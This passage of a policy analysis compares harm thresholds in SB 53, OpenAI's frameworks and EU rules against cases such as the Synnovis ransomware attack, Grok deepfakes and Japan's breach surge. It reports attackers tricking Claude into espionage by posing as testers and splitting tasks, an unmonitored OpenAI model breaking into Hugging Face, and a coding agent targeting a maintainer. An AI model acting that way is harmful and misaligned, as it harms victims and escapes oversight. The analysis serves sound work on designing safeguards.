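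These numbers are still much better than those available for other attacks. A 2021 attack on Ireland's hospitals delayed treatment for scores of patients with cancer and other serious conditions, but health executives told reporters they had no figures for specific harms. In Alabama, a mother alleged in a lawsuit that a 2019 ransomware attack had led to her baby's death by keeping doctors from seeing fetal monitoring results. The hospital settled, so no court decided whether she was right. The count of deaths from cyberattacks may be low partly because few hospitals have investigated whether attacks caused deaths.

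The Synnovis attack falls far below the numerical thresholds. It involved one death, while SB 53 requires at least 51 casualties, and even the $50 million that Qilin demanded is a twentieth of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. The attack probably meets the sufficient-harm test, because thousands of people waited for care and some came to harm, although nobody measured how much suffering the waiting itself caused.

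### Espionage with no visible damage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding flaws, testing stolen passwords, and extracting data and sorting it by intelligence value.

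Anthropic reports no damaged equipment or interrupted service, so the campaign fails both the physical-damage and disruption tests. It also caused no obvious suffering. Straub's definition separately covers harm that compromises national security. The theft of government secrets could qualify, but Anthropic has not published what the attackers stole.

Few people would call the campaign unimportant. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response on ten cases, some of them real. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation. The criteria allow this without confirmed harm if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals a model's weights, or if the developer loses control of a model. The campaign fits only the last of these, and only if tricking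 a model into working for spies counts as loss of control. Still, it makes sense to escalate a case because of what the attackers were able to do, which a test based on suffering does not allow.

SB 53 would probably exclude the campaign even if it had caused $2 billion in damage, because people supervised it. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. A two-minute review may not be "meaningful" oversight, but the operators also authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision on which data to take, which is harder to dismiss as a formality.

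The operators had reason to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. With a more reliable model, they could have checked less, and the same campaign might have met SB 53's condition. The July 2025 version of the bill would have avoided this problem. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), that version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The longer phrase fits an operation against 30 targets much better than "single incident" alone.

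### Medical records that nobody can take back

Suppose hackers use a model to break into a chain of clinics and publish the records of a million named patients, including psychiatric notes, HIV results and abortions. The clinics keep working because the hackers only copied the files. The attack therefore fails both the disruption test and the physical-damage test, yet it could ruin many people's lives. Of the four cases, this one supports Straub most strongly, and it is better than his own example of leaked browsing history because its scale is clear.

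A smaller release of this kind followed the Synnovis attack, when Qilin published stolen files on 20 June 2024. Synnovis obtained an injunction against anyone using or republishing them, but anyone who had already read a patient's diagnosis would still know it. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) explains that the files were so fragmented that it took more than a year to work out which organisations they came from. Scroxton's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (2026) reports that another NHS trust, in Essex, had confirmed by June 2026 that its patients' data was among them. Patients who don't know their records are public won't be distressed about it yet, though somebody could already be using the records to blackmail them.

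Suppose that one in a thousand of the million patients develops a lasting depression. That makes 1,000 people, far above SB 53's threshold of 50, but it is unclear whether lasting depression is a "serious injury". Some of SB 53's reporting rules specify "bodily injury", while its definition of catastrophic risk omits the word "bodily". A court could infer that the legislature meant to include psychiatric injury there, or could decide that the drafters were inconsistent. The property-damage threshold is unlikely to be met, because patients would have to lose an average of more than $1,000 each in property.

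OpenAI does not say whether "grave injury" includes mental illness. If it does, 1,000 cases would still fall short of "thousands", but a rate of one in 200 would give 5,000. Whether the leak met the threshold would then depend on the rate of illness, which nobody has measured for a leak like this.

Smaller breaches are more likely to fall below a harm threshold. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds.

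### A payments outage in numbers

Suppose that an attack stops electronic payments for 10 million people for four days, and that each person loses $60 a day on average. These numbers are invented to test the thresholds:

10,000,000 people × 4 days × $60 = $2.4 billion

The loss grows by $600 million a day, so it passes $1 billion during the second day. Whether it passes SB 53's threshold depends on how much of the $60 is lost property. If $45 is lost wages and sales and $15 is spoiled stock and other lost property, only $600 million of the total clearly counts. The outage would pass the threshold only if more than $25 of the $60 were lost property.

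Even if a rule counted all economic loss, its drafters would have to decide whether to subtract purchases that people postpone. Someone who cannot buy shoes on Tuesday may buy them the following Monday. If later purchases offset two-thirds of the $2.4 billion, the net loss would be $800 million, again below the threshold.

None of this changes the result for OpenAI's figure. Even at its lowest reading, $200 billion, the threshold is 83 times the total loss, and the outage would have to last 333 days to reach it. With the same daily loss per person, an outage across a country of 340 million people would reach it in about ten days. OpenAI's figure therefore covers attacks on payments only if they shut down payments across a very large economy for more than a week.

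The average also does not show how unevenly the harm falls. Losing $240 over four days is an annoyance for somebody with savings and a full fridge, but somebody with no cash who needs to buy insulin could be in danger by the third day. The sufficient-harm test focuses on people who cannot buy food or medicine, which is an advantage over a dollar total that treats every lost dollar alike. But a developer would have to estimate how many such people there are, and "sufficiently serious" does not specify how many would be enough.

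### Judging an attacker and judging a model

The comparison with cyberterrorism works well for deciding which harms count. Four days without payments are equally harmful whether a judge assesses them afterward or a developer assesses them beforehand. Straub's argument about distress applies to the medical records whether or not the hackers are terrorists.

The comparison works less well for timing. People usually call something cyberterrorism after an attack, although British law also punishes preparation. After the Synnovis attack, investigators with access to the patient's records took about a year to publish their findings on one death. A developer has to judge such harms before they happen, so it needs to estimate their probability as well as their size. Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of the payments outage from 1% to 3%. The outage would cost $2.4 billion, but the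 model would add only $48 million a year in expected losses. A definition of cyberterrorism gives no guidance on which of these figures to compare with a threshold, because people normally apply it after an attack.

Motive also matters much more to the terrorism label than to the harm test, because the patients were harmed equally whatever Qilin's motive was. Qilin demanded money, but in an interview with Bloomberg News it also suggested that the attack was justified retaliation for Britain's involvement in unspecified wars. If that was an excuse, Qilin is an ordinary extortion gang, but if it was sincere, the attack starts to look political, and US law, for one, can treat retaliation against a government as terrorism.

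A developer can rarely discover an attacker's motive. The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. The High biological level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accordingly specifies the attacker's skill rather than motive, although OpenAI describes the risk behind it as more frequent "biological or chemical terror events". Motive still helps in estimating the number of attempts, because far more groups want ransom money than want to frighten a population by cutting off its payments.

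Errors also have different consequences. Someone wrongly called a cyberterrorist can face a long prison sentence and stigma after release. When a developer sets an AI threshold too low, most of the people whose requests it refuses or whose access it restricts have done nothing wrong. Anthropic points out that the abilities the spies exploited are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. A hospital's security team could lose a tool that helps it keep out a gang like Qilin.

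Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI made the system mandatory for its most capable training runs because it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Misuse was therefore not the main reason for the requirement, but the figure gives some idea of what a strict safeguard can cost.

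These differences justify treating doubt differently. In a criminal trial, doubt favours the accused. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes roughly the reverse for models, which the company has treated as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is reasonable because a developer can later loosen a restriction, but time served in prison cannot be returned. A severity threshold can therefore include harms too uncertain for a criminal definition.

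A developer's harm threshold may need wording at least as precise as a legal definition. A court interpreting "serious" has no stake in the result and publishes its reasons, whereas a developer interpreting "sufficiently serious" is deciding whether its own product needs expensive safeguards, and it may have a competitor about to release a similar model.

### Turning "sufficient" into measurements

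To be usable, the sufficient-harm test would have to specify which kinds of harm count, how to measure each, and how to respond at each level. One model is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which tells banks and other financial firms how to judge whether a computer failure is serious. Gomez and colleagues list several of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states affected, or a financial impact above €100,000. The payments outage would exceed the thresholds for clients, duration and cost without anyone having to decide whether it was catastrophic. DORA's thresholds are too low for this test, but a developer could use the same method with higher ones.

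The table shows what an AI version might look like. Its figures are illustrative, except for the 50 casualties and the $1 billion, which come from SB 53.

| Kind of harm | Measure | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and lasting injury, including diagnosed mental illness | People | 10 | More than 50 |
| Loss of an essential service | People affected × days without it | 100,000 | 10 million |
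| Exposure of intimate records | People identified | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Economic loss, including income never recovered | Dollars | $100 million | More than $1 billion |

At the lower level, a developer would watch for attempts to use the model in such attacks, close the accounts involved and report what it found. At the upper level, the developer would need safeguards before release, such as trained refusals, automated screening and restricted access to the riskiest functions. OpenAI's figures could remain as a third level, at which the developer withholds the model until it has much stronger protection.

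The payments outage reaches the upper level regardless of how anyone classifies lost income, because 10 million people without payments for four days makes 40 million person-days. The release of a million medical records also reaches the upper level, and showing this doesn't require measuring the patients' distress.

The Synnovis attack reaches the lower level if the 11,862 postponed appointments and procedures were delayed by nine days on average, which is likely because the disruption lasted for months. The espionage campaign reaches neither level on the facts Anthropic has published. That seems fair for a test of harm, but it also seems a reason to keep a separate rule, like that of Gomez and colleagues, for incidents that reveal a dangerous ability.

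These measures partly account for reversibility because they count every day that each person goes without a service. Gomez and colleagues suggest a fuller assessment in four steps, based on whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Synnovis had restored its systems within about six months, but nobody can restore the privacy of the patients in the published files. Because exposure of records is permanent from the first day, the table counts only the number of people exposed and ignores duration.

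A graded test also needs a rule for attacks that do several kinds of harm at once. The Synnovis attack, for example, involved a death, lost services and a data leak. Gomez and colleagues found that their severity scale scored each kind of harm separately, so an incident could be moderately bad in several ways and never count as severe. A developer could treat an attack that reaches the lower level on three measures as reaching the upper level, though the choice of three is arbitrary.

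Harm is harder to link to a model at lower severity levels. Criminals crippled Synnovis in 2024, before today's most capable models existed, so a developer cannot conclude that a model is dangerous just because someone could use it for an attack of that size. The developer would have to estimate how many more such attacks the model makes likely, or how much cheaper it makes them. This is hard, but OpenAI already faces the same problem at its High cyber level, where it describes the danger as a larger volume of familiar attacks.

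### The case for counting only deaths and dollars

A developer could reject all of this and keep a threshold that counts only deaths and financial losses. The best argument for this is that counting other kinds of harm may not change what the developer tests for hacking. Breaking into a hospital network takes the same skills whether the intruder then encrypts the files, publishes them or sells them to a foreign government. If a model can hack well enough to threaten hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, the safeguards that follow will also protect medical records. OpenAI also tracks only risks it can measure. It can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but it is hard to imagine a test that predicts how many patients would become depressed after a leak.

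Non-physical harm tends to cause deaths and financial losses once it is large enough. A months-long payments outage, for example, would bankrupt firms and leave people without medicine. On this view, a test that counts only deaths and financial losses misses mostly medium-sized harms, which a developer can handle through usage policies and account bans. Counting only these two harms also keeps attention on the worst cases, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its high thresholds, and gives developers less excuse to monitor users for every kind of harm.

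Deaths and financial losses are also easier to verify, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. In the Synnovis case, confirming a single death took a year. Public opinion offers little further support, because Shandler and colleagues found a lethality threshold for retaliation, not for safeguards.

The argument is convincing for the highest level, where a developer might stop working on a model. It is weaker below that, because the kinds of harm that count affect how early safeguards start, even if they do not change the test. A model far too weak to cause $200 billion of damage might still help an amateur break into a badly defended clinic. If only enormous death tolls and financial losses count, the developer has no severity-based reason to protect that model before release.

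The argument also does not support SB 53's focus on property, because lost wages are a monetary loss too. Counting lost wages would resolve most of the doubt about the payments outage, but it would capture little of the harm to patients in the medical-records case, who mainly lose their privacy and, for some, their health.

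## Harms that build up from many small acts

A severity threshold can miss harm that builds up from many small acts, even if it counts lost privacy, mental illness and disruption. Suppose gangs use AI models to extort money from 400 companies in a year, and each attack costs its victim $5 million. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion damage figure in SB 53. But SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident, and each attack does only 1/200 of the required amount. If the attacks are separate incidents, none of them counts, even if they meet the law's other conditions.

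This case is fairly easy because each attack can be dated and its damage measured in dollars, but it is uncertain how much of the damage AI caused. Gangs extorted companies long before they had AI, so suppose they would have carried out 300 of the attacks without it. The models then added 100 attacks, or $500 million of damage. If the gangs relied equally on two developers' models, each developer's share is $250 million, which is only a quarter of the threshold even when a whole year of attacks is added together.

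Other diffuse harms are harder to add up. The harms of a humiliating fake photograph, a false news story and a week of paranoia can't be measured in a common unit, and some harms have no clear start or end.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues looked for such gaps while designing their criteria for escalating AI incidents. They considered 27 possible criteria, taken from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules of fields such as public health and finance. They kept eight:

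- whether AI contributed to the harm;
- whether the incident is within scope;
- whether it calls for immediate escalation, as the theft of a model's weights does;
- whether it belongs to a pattern of related incidents;
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe that harm was;
- whether it could spread across borders;
- whether anyone can reverse the harm;
- whether it was a near miss that warns of something worse.

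An assessor works through the criteria and then escalates the incident, issues an alert or takes no action. The team tried this on ten incidents.

| Incident | Many small acts? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign that used Claude | No | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Yes | Escalate |
| Psychological harm linked to chatbots | Yes | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Yes | Escalate |
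| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Yes | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | No | Alert |
| AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | No | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | No | No action |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | No | No action |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | No | No action |

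The middle column shows why diffuse harm is so important in their framework, although the column itself is not part of it. Four of the five incidents the team escalated built up from many small acts.

From these tests and a comparison with existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that cause serious incidents to go undetected:

- The rule applies only to confirmed harm. A developer that discovers a theft of model weights cannot see what the thief does with them.
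- The rule treats each incident separately, so small related incidents never add up.
- The threshold uses legal terms that nobody can test quickly, such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.
- The rule covers only distinct events, although some harms are standing conditions: ongoing harms across a population, with no clear start, end or single incident.

The 400 extortion attacks fall below the harm threshold because each one is assessed separately, and adding their harms together could fix that. Aggregation would help much less with an ongoing condition, because there may be no separate incidents to add.

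An incident that reaches Level 4 on the team's severity scale warrants escalation. The team also escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm, though neither reached Level 4 in any one category of harm. The framework permits this because an assessor who finds the severity too low then considers whether the harm crosses borders and whether it is reversible. But the severity scale is the part of the framework most like a developer's threshold, and used alone it would have excluded two of the cases that the team thought most deserved a response.

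Gomez and colleagues think the scale is at fault because it lacks adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. They also suggest raising an incident's severity when its victims are especially vulnerable, such as children, which might have moved the deepfakes up to Level 4. The other criteria may also be too easy to meet. Almost anything that happens on a global platform crosses borders, so the cross-border criterion does little to separate serious harms from minor ones.

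The test cannot settle this, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every type of risk. They also varied details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. That is a good way to find gaps in a framework, but it doesn't show that a second team would reach the same judgments.

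### Deepfakes from thousands of users

Gomez and colleagues left the attacker's intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely establish it early and the need for a response does not depend on it. Health authorities likewise respond to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent makes sense for incident response, but their list therefore mixes misuse with unintended harm, and a misuse threshold has to separate the two.

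The misuse of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had no central organiser. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok had posted over eight days. About 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each, so any one user may not have looked like a major offender.

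The best-known figure, about 6,700 images an hour, comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), she spent 24 hours counting images that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. Gomez and colleagues describe this as the peak rate, which is doubtful because The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, an average of about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million sexualised images of men, women and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images.

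These counts differ partly because the researchers used different definitions and covered different periods. They are also counts of images, and one woman may appear in fifty images, so they don't measure how many people Grok's users harmed.

The harm from Grok's sexualized images is simple to aggregate because one company's product made every image. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the whole episode as a single incident. Even taken together, the three million images would not fall under SB 53, which counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

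It is also hard to say when the episode ended. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such material was on the website months later and disappeared only after reporters asked about it.

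The European Union has since avoided the threshold problem by banning AI nudification apps outright. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December and carries fines of up to €35 million. A flat ban needs no image count or severity scale, so it works well when every act is wrong on its own. But this ban may not have been necessary. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the EU's existing rules on systemic risks from large platforms should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more regulation or better enforcement.

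### Influence campaigns

A ban of that kind on propaganda would be hard to write. Gomez and colleagues describe how Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded operations that used AI to mass-produce fake news articles. A network called Doppelgänger distributed them on websites that imitated real news outlets. A related network called Pravda, with more than 280 websites, planted pro-Kremlin disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. The media auditor NewsGuard tested ten major chatbots and found that they repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time.

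None of these figures measures harm. The number of websites indicates how much effort the GRU made, but fake articles don't mislead anyone unless people read them. The 33% shows how chatbots answered an auditor's questions, not how many ordinary users asked similar questions or believed the answers. A severity threshold would need a figure such as the number of people who changed their vote because of a false story, which nobody knows.

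Existing thresholds provide little help with these harms. OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk, and Google's manipulation threshold may apply only to people who interact with the model themselves. Most experts in the 2017 cyberterrorism survey did not count even online posts meant to inflame deadly riots as cyberterrorism.

Developers may not notice such a campaign. Gomez and colleagues found that the GRU operations produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered them, and the team concludes that developers would have missed the pattern even if they had pooled all their data.

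### Distress without an attacker

Nobody intends the psychological harm linked to chatbots, so it is not misuse. It still belongs in the comparison because it is the clearest example of ongoing harm, which a threshold based on incidents cannot capture.

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure combines separate estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, had possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had suicidal thoughts or relied too much on the chatbot emotionally. With the same number of users, the second group is 1.2 million people, though some of them may belong to both groups.

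Neither estimate measures how many people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are distressed. This doesn't rule out that the chatbot made some users worse, and Gomez and colleagues note reports of hospitalisations and deaths. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

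A fixed threshold would also work badly. If a regulator set it at 100,000 affected users a week, ChatGPT would exceed it every week, and the threshold would soon be useless as an alarm. The number of affected users also depends on how popular the product is. If ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to a billion and the affected share stayed at 0.07%, the number would rise from 560,000 to 700,000 with no change in the model.

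### Japan's breach reports

Data breaches in Japan are a better test of how to measure a diffuse harm, because a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has published monthly counts. The counts, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), cover breaches by unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
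| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the average for April to June and five times the rate for September. Most of the breaches were fairly small. Of the 830 reports, 588 involved 100,000 people or fewer, and only four involved more than ten million. The number was unknown for another 197.

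How abnormal the October rate is depends on the baseline. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 incidents for the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day, which makes the October rate 15 times as high. But *Cybersecurity 2025* (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2025) reports 1,087 cases of unauthorised access in July to September 2024 alone, or 11.8 a day, which makes the October rate only 4.4 times as high. The two totals may have been counted differently. An attack on a single contractor can also distort a baseline. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the hacking of MK System had pushed up the national totals for fiscal 2024.

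The choice of what to count matters as much as the baseline. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. On 13 November, hackers attacked KARTE, a business service run by the company Plaid. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) puts the number of affected companies at about 2,200. If each filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) uses a different count and gives 193 incidents for October, up 138% on September. That increase is large, but less than half the increase in the commission's daily rate.

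The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI caused the surge. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) calls it a wave of AI-powered attacks, while Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says more cautiously that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The commission's table does not mention AI. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators found about 1,000 suspect servers, most of them hosting AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. The servers had been active since October, which fits the timing of the surge well.

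*Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) describes attacks in which AI helped hackers work at a larger scale, though the attacks still depended on old systems and weak security. Nobody has published what share of the 830 reports involved AI or which models the attackers used, so a developer could not use the increase to calculate its own model's contribution.

### Adding related incidents together

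DORA, which makes financial firms in the EU report "major" computer failures, also has a rule for smaller incidents that recur. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), these count as one major incident if at least two occurred within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms have to check for such recurring incidents every month.

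Suppose the same software fault takes a bank's payment app offline for an hour on four occasions in five months. Each failure affects a different 40,000 of the bank's million customers and costs the bank €30,000. No single failure is major, because each stays below the thresholds of 100,000 customers and €100,000. Together they affect 160,000 customers and cost €120,000. Since a failure of a critical service is normally major if it crosses two thresholds, the bank has to report the four failures as one major incident.

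The European Commission's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) sets almost identical conditions outside finance, for certain companies under the EU's general cybersecurity law. DORA's cost threshold also includes lost revenue, and firms may not subtract money they later recover, so it avoids two of the uncertainties in SB 53.

This rule would need some changes to apply to the 400 extortion attacks. If the attacks came evenly through the year, any six-month period would contain 200 of them and $1 billion of damage. SB 53's threshold is *more than* $1 billion, so the combined total would fall just short of it. Over twelve months, the total would be $2 billion, well above the threshold. The length of the period can therefore decide whether the attacks meet the threshold, and no length is obviously right.

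Deciding what counts as the same root cause is a bigger problem. A bank can usually tell when one fault caused two failures of its app, but this is harder with AI misuse. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of common cause for AI incidents: technical, such as a shared model or dataset; capability, such as similar behaviour appearing in several models; and contextual, such as a shared attacker. "The same model" is much too broad for a popular model, because it would combine every fraud and break-in committed with it. "The same jailbreak" or "the same gang" would be more useful, though if a gang switched models, its attacks would be split between developers.

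A definition in the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. As the European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidelines on serious incidents, it covers harm to people's collective interests that has common features and occurs at the same time in at least three member states. But the same operator must be responsible, so the definition would fit Grok's images better than 400 attacks by unrelated gangs.

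DORA also relies on each firm knowing about its own failures, but with AI misuse the information is split between the developer and the victim. A developer may see somebody ask its model for help with a break-in but rarely learns how much the victim lost, while the victim doesn't know which model the attacker used. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers often have the earliest view of a risk and the least incentive to report it, and give this as a reason for mandatory reporting. They are probably right, but a duty on developers alone would not reveal the losses. Victims or their insurers would have to report too, and somebody would have to match the reports.

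### Monitoring the rate

When there are no separate incidents to add up, Gomez and colleagues propose tracking how common a harm is. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. A regulator could require a report when the rate jumps above its baseline, rises steadily over a set period or crosses a fixed limit for one kind of harm.

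The Japanese figures show how such an alarm could work. If *x* is the number of reports in a period and λ the number to expect from the baseline, a simple measure of surprise is

$$z = \frac{x - \lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

which is the difference in standard deviations if reports arrive independently. With April to June as the baseline, *z* is 2.8 for July, 4.5 for August, 10.3 for September and 78 for the first half of October. An alarm set at 3 would have gone off at the end of August, a month before the surge.

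This is encouraging, but breach reports are not independent, since one hacked contractor can produce hundreds of them. The counts therefore vary more than the formula assumes, and an alarm set at 3 would often go off falsely. The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with the summer 2024 rate of 11.8 a day, August and September would both have looked quieter than normal, and the alarm would not have gone off until October.

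Most harms from AI have no baseline yet. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental-health tests around difficult cases, that the error rates do not represent average use, and that the tests may change. A higher score next year might therefore mean a better model or an easier test. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed measurements, developers will in effect set their own baselines. A developer that starts measuring when a harm is already common would have a high baseline, so the harm would be less likely to trigger an alarm.

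Outside researchers can sometimes measure these harms. AI Forensics was able to track how Grok's images changed because Grok posted them publicly on X. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its users' private conversations unless the company provides access.

A fixed limit for chatbot distress would be triggered permanently. An alarm based on change avoids this, but it can miss harm that stays constant or grows slowly. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania every week for ten years, the rate never changes and the alarm never sounds. A harm that increases by 5% a month might never count as a spike, yet it would grow by 80% in a year. To catch both, a developer could also compare the rate with a fixed starting year and be required to explain a high but stable rate once a year. Crossing a fixed limit could then lead to an investigation, while a sudden rise would call for new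 safeguards within days.

### Lawful speech

Counting break-ins raises few free speech problems, because hacking is illegal at any scale. But people write far more about politics before an election, and many now use AI to do so. An alarm that counted AI-written political messages would go off in every campaign, and most of the messages it counted would be lawful. If a developer responded by restricting political requests, it would block ordinary voters as well as propagandists.

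A developer could reduce this risk by counting only acts that are wrong on their own. Doppelgänger's imitation of real news outlets would count, and so would a sexualised image of a real person made without their consent. An honest leaflet would not, even if a political party used AI to produce a million versions. This approach would miss some effective propaganda that uses no fake identities or false claims, but a company that tried to limit such material would be deciding how much political persuasion is too much.

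Monitoring distress has a different drawback, since it requires classifying some of the most private conversations people have. A developer can publish an overall rate without identifying anyone, but the same classifier can also flag individual users. People who expect to be flagged may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, which would lower the measured rate without making anyone safer.
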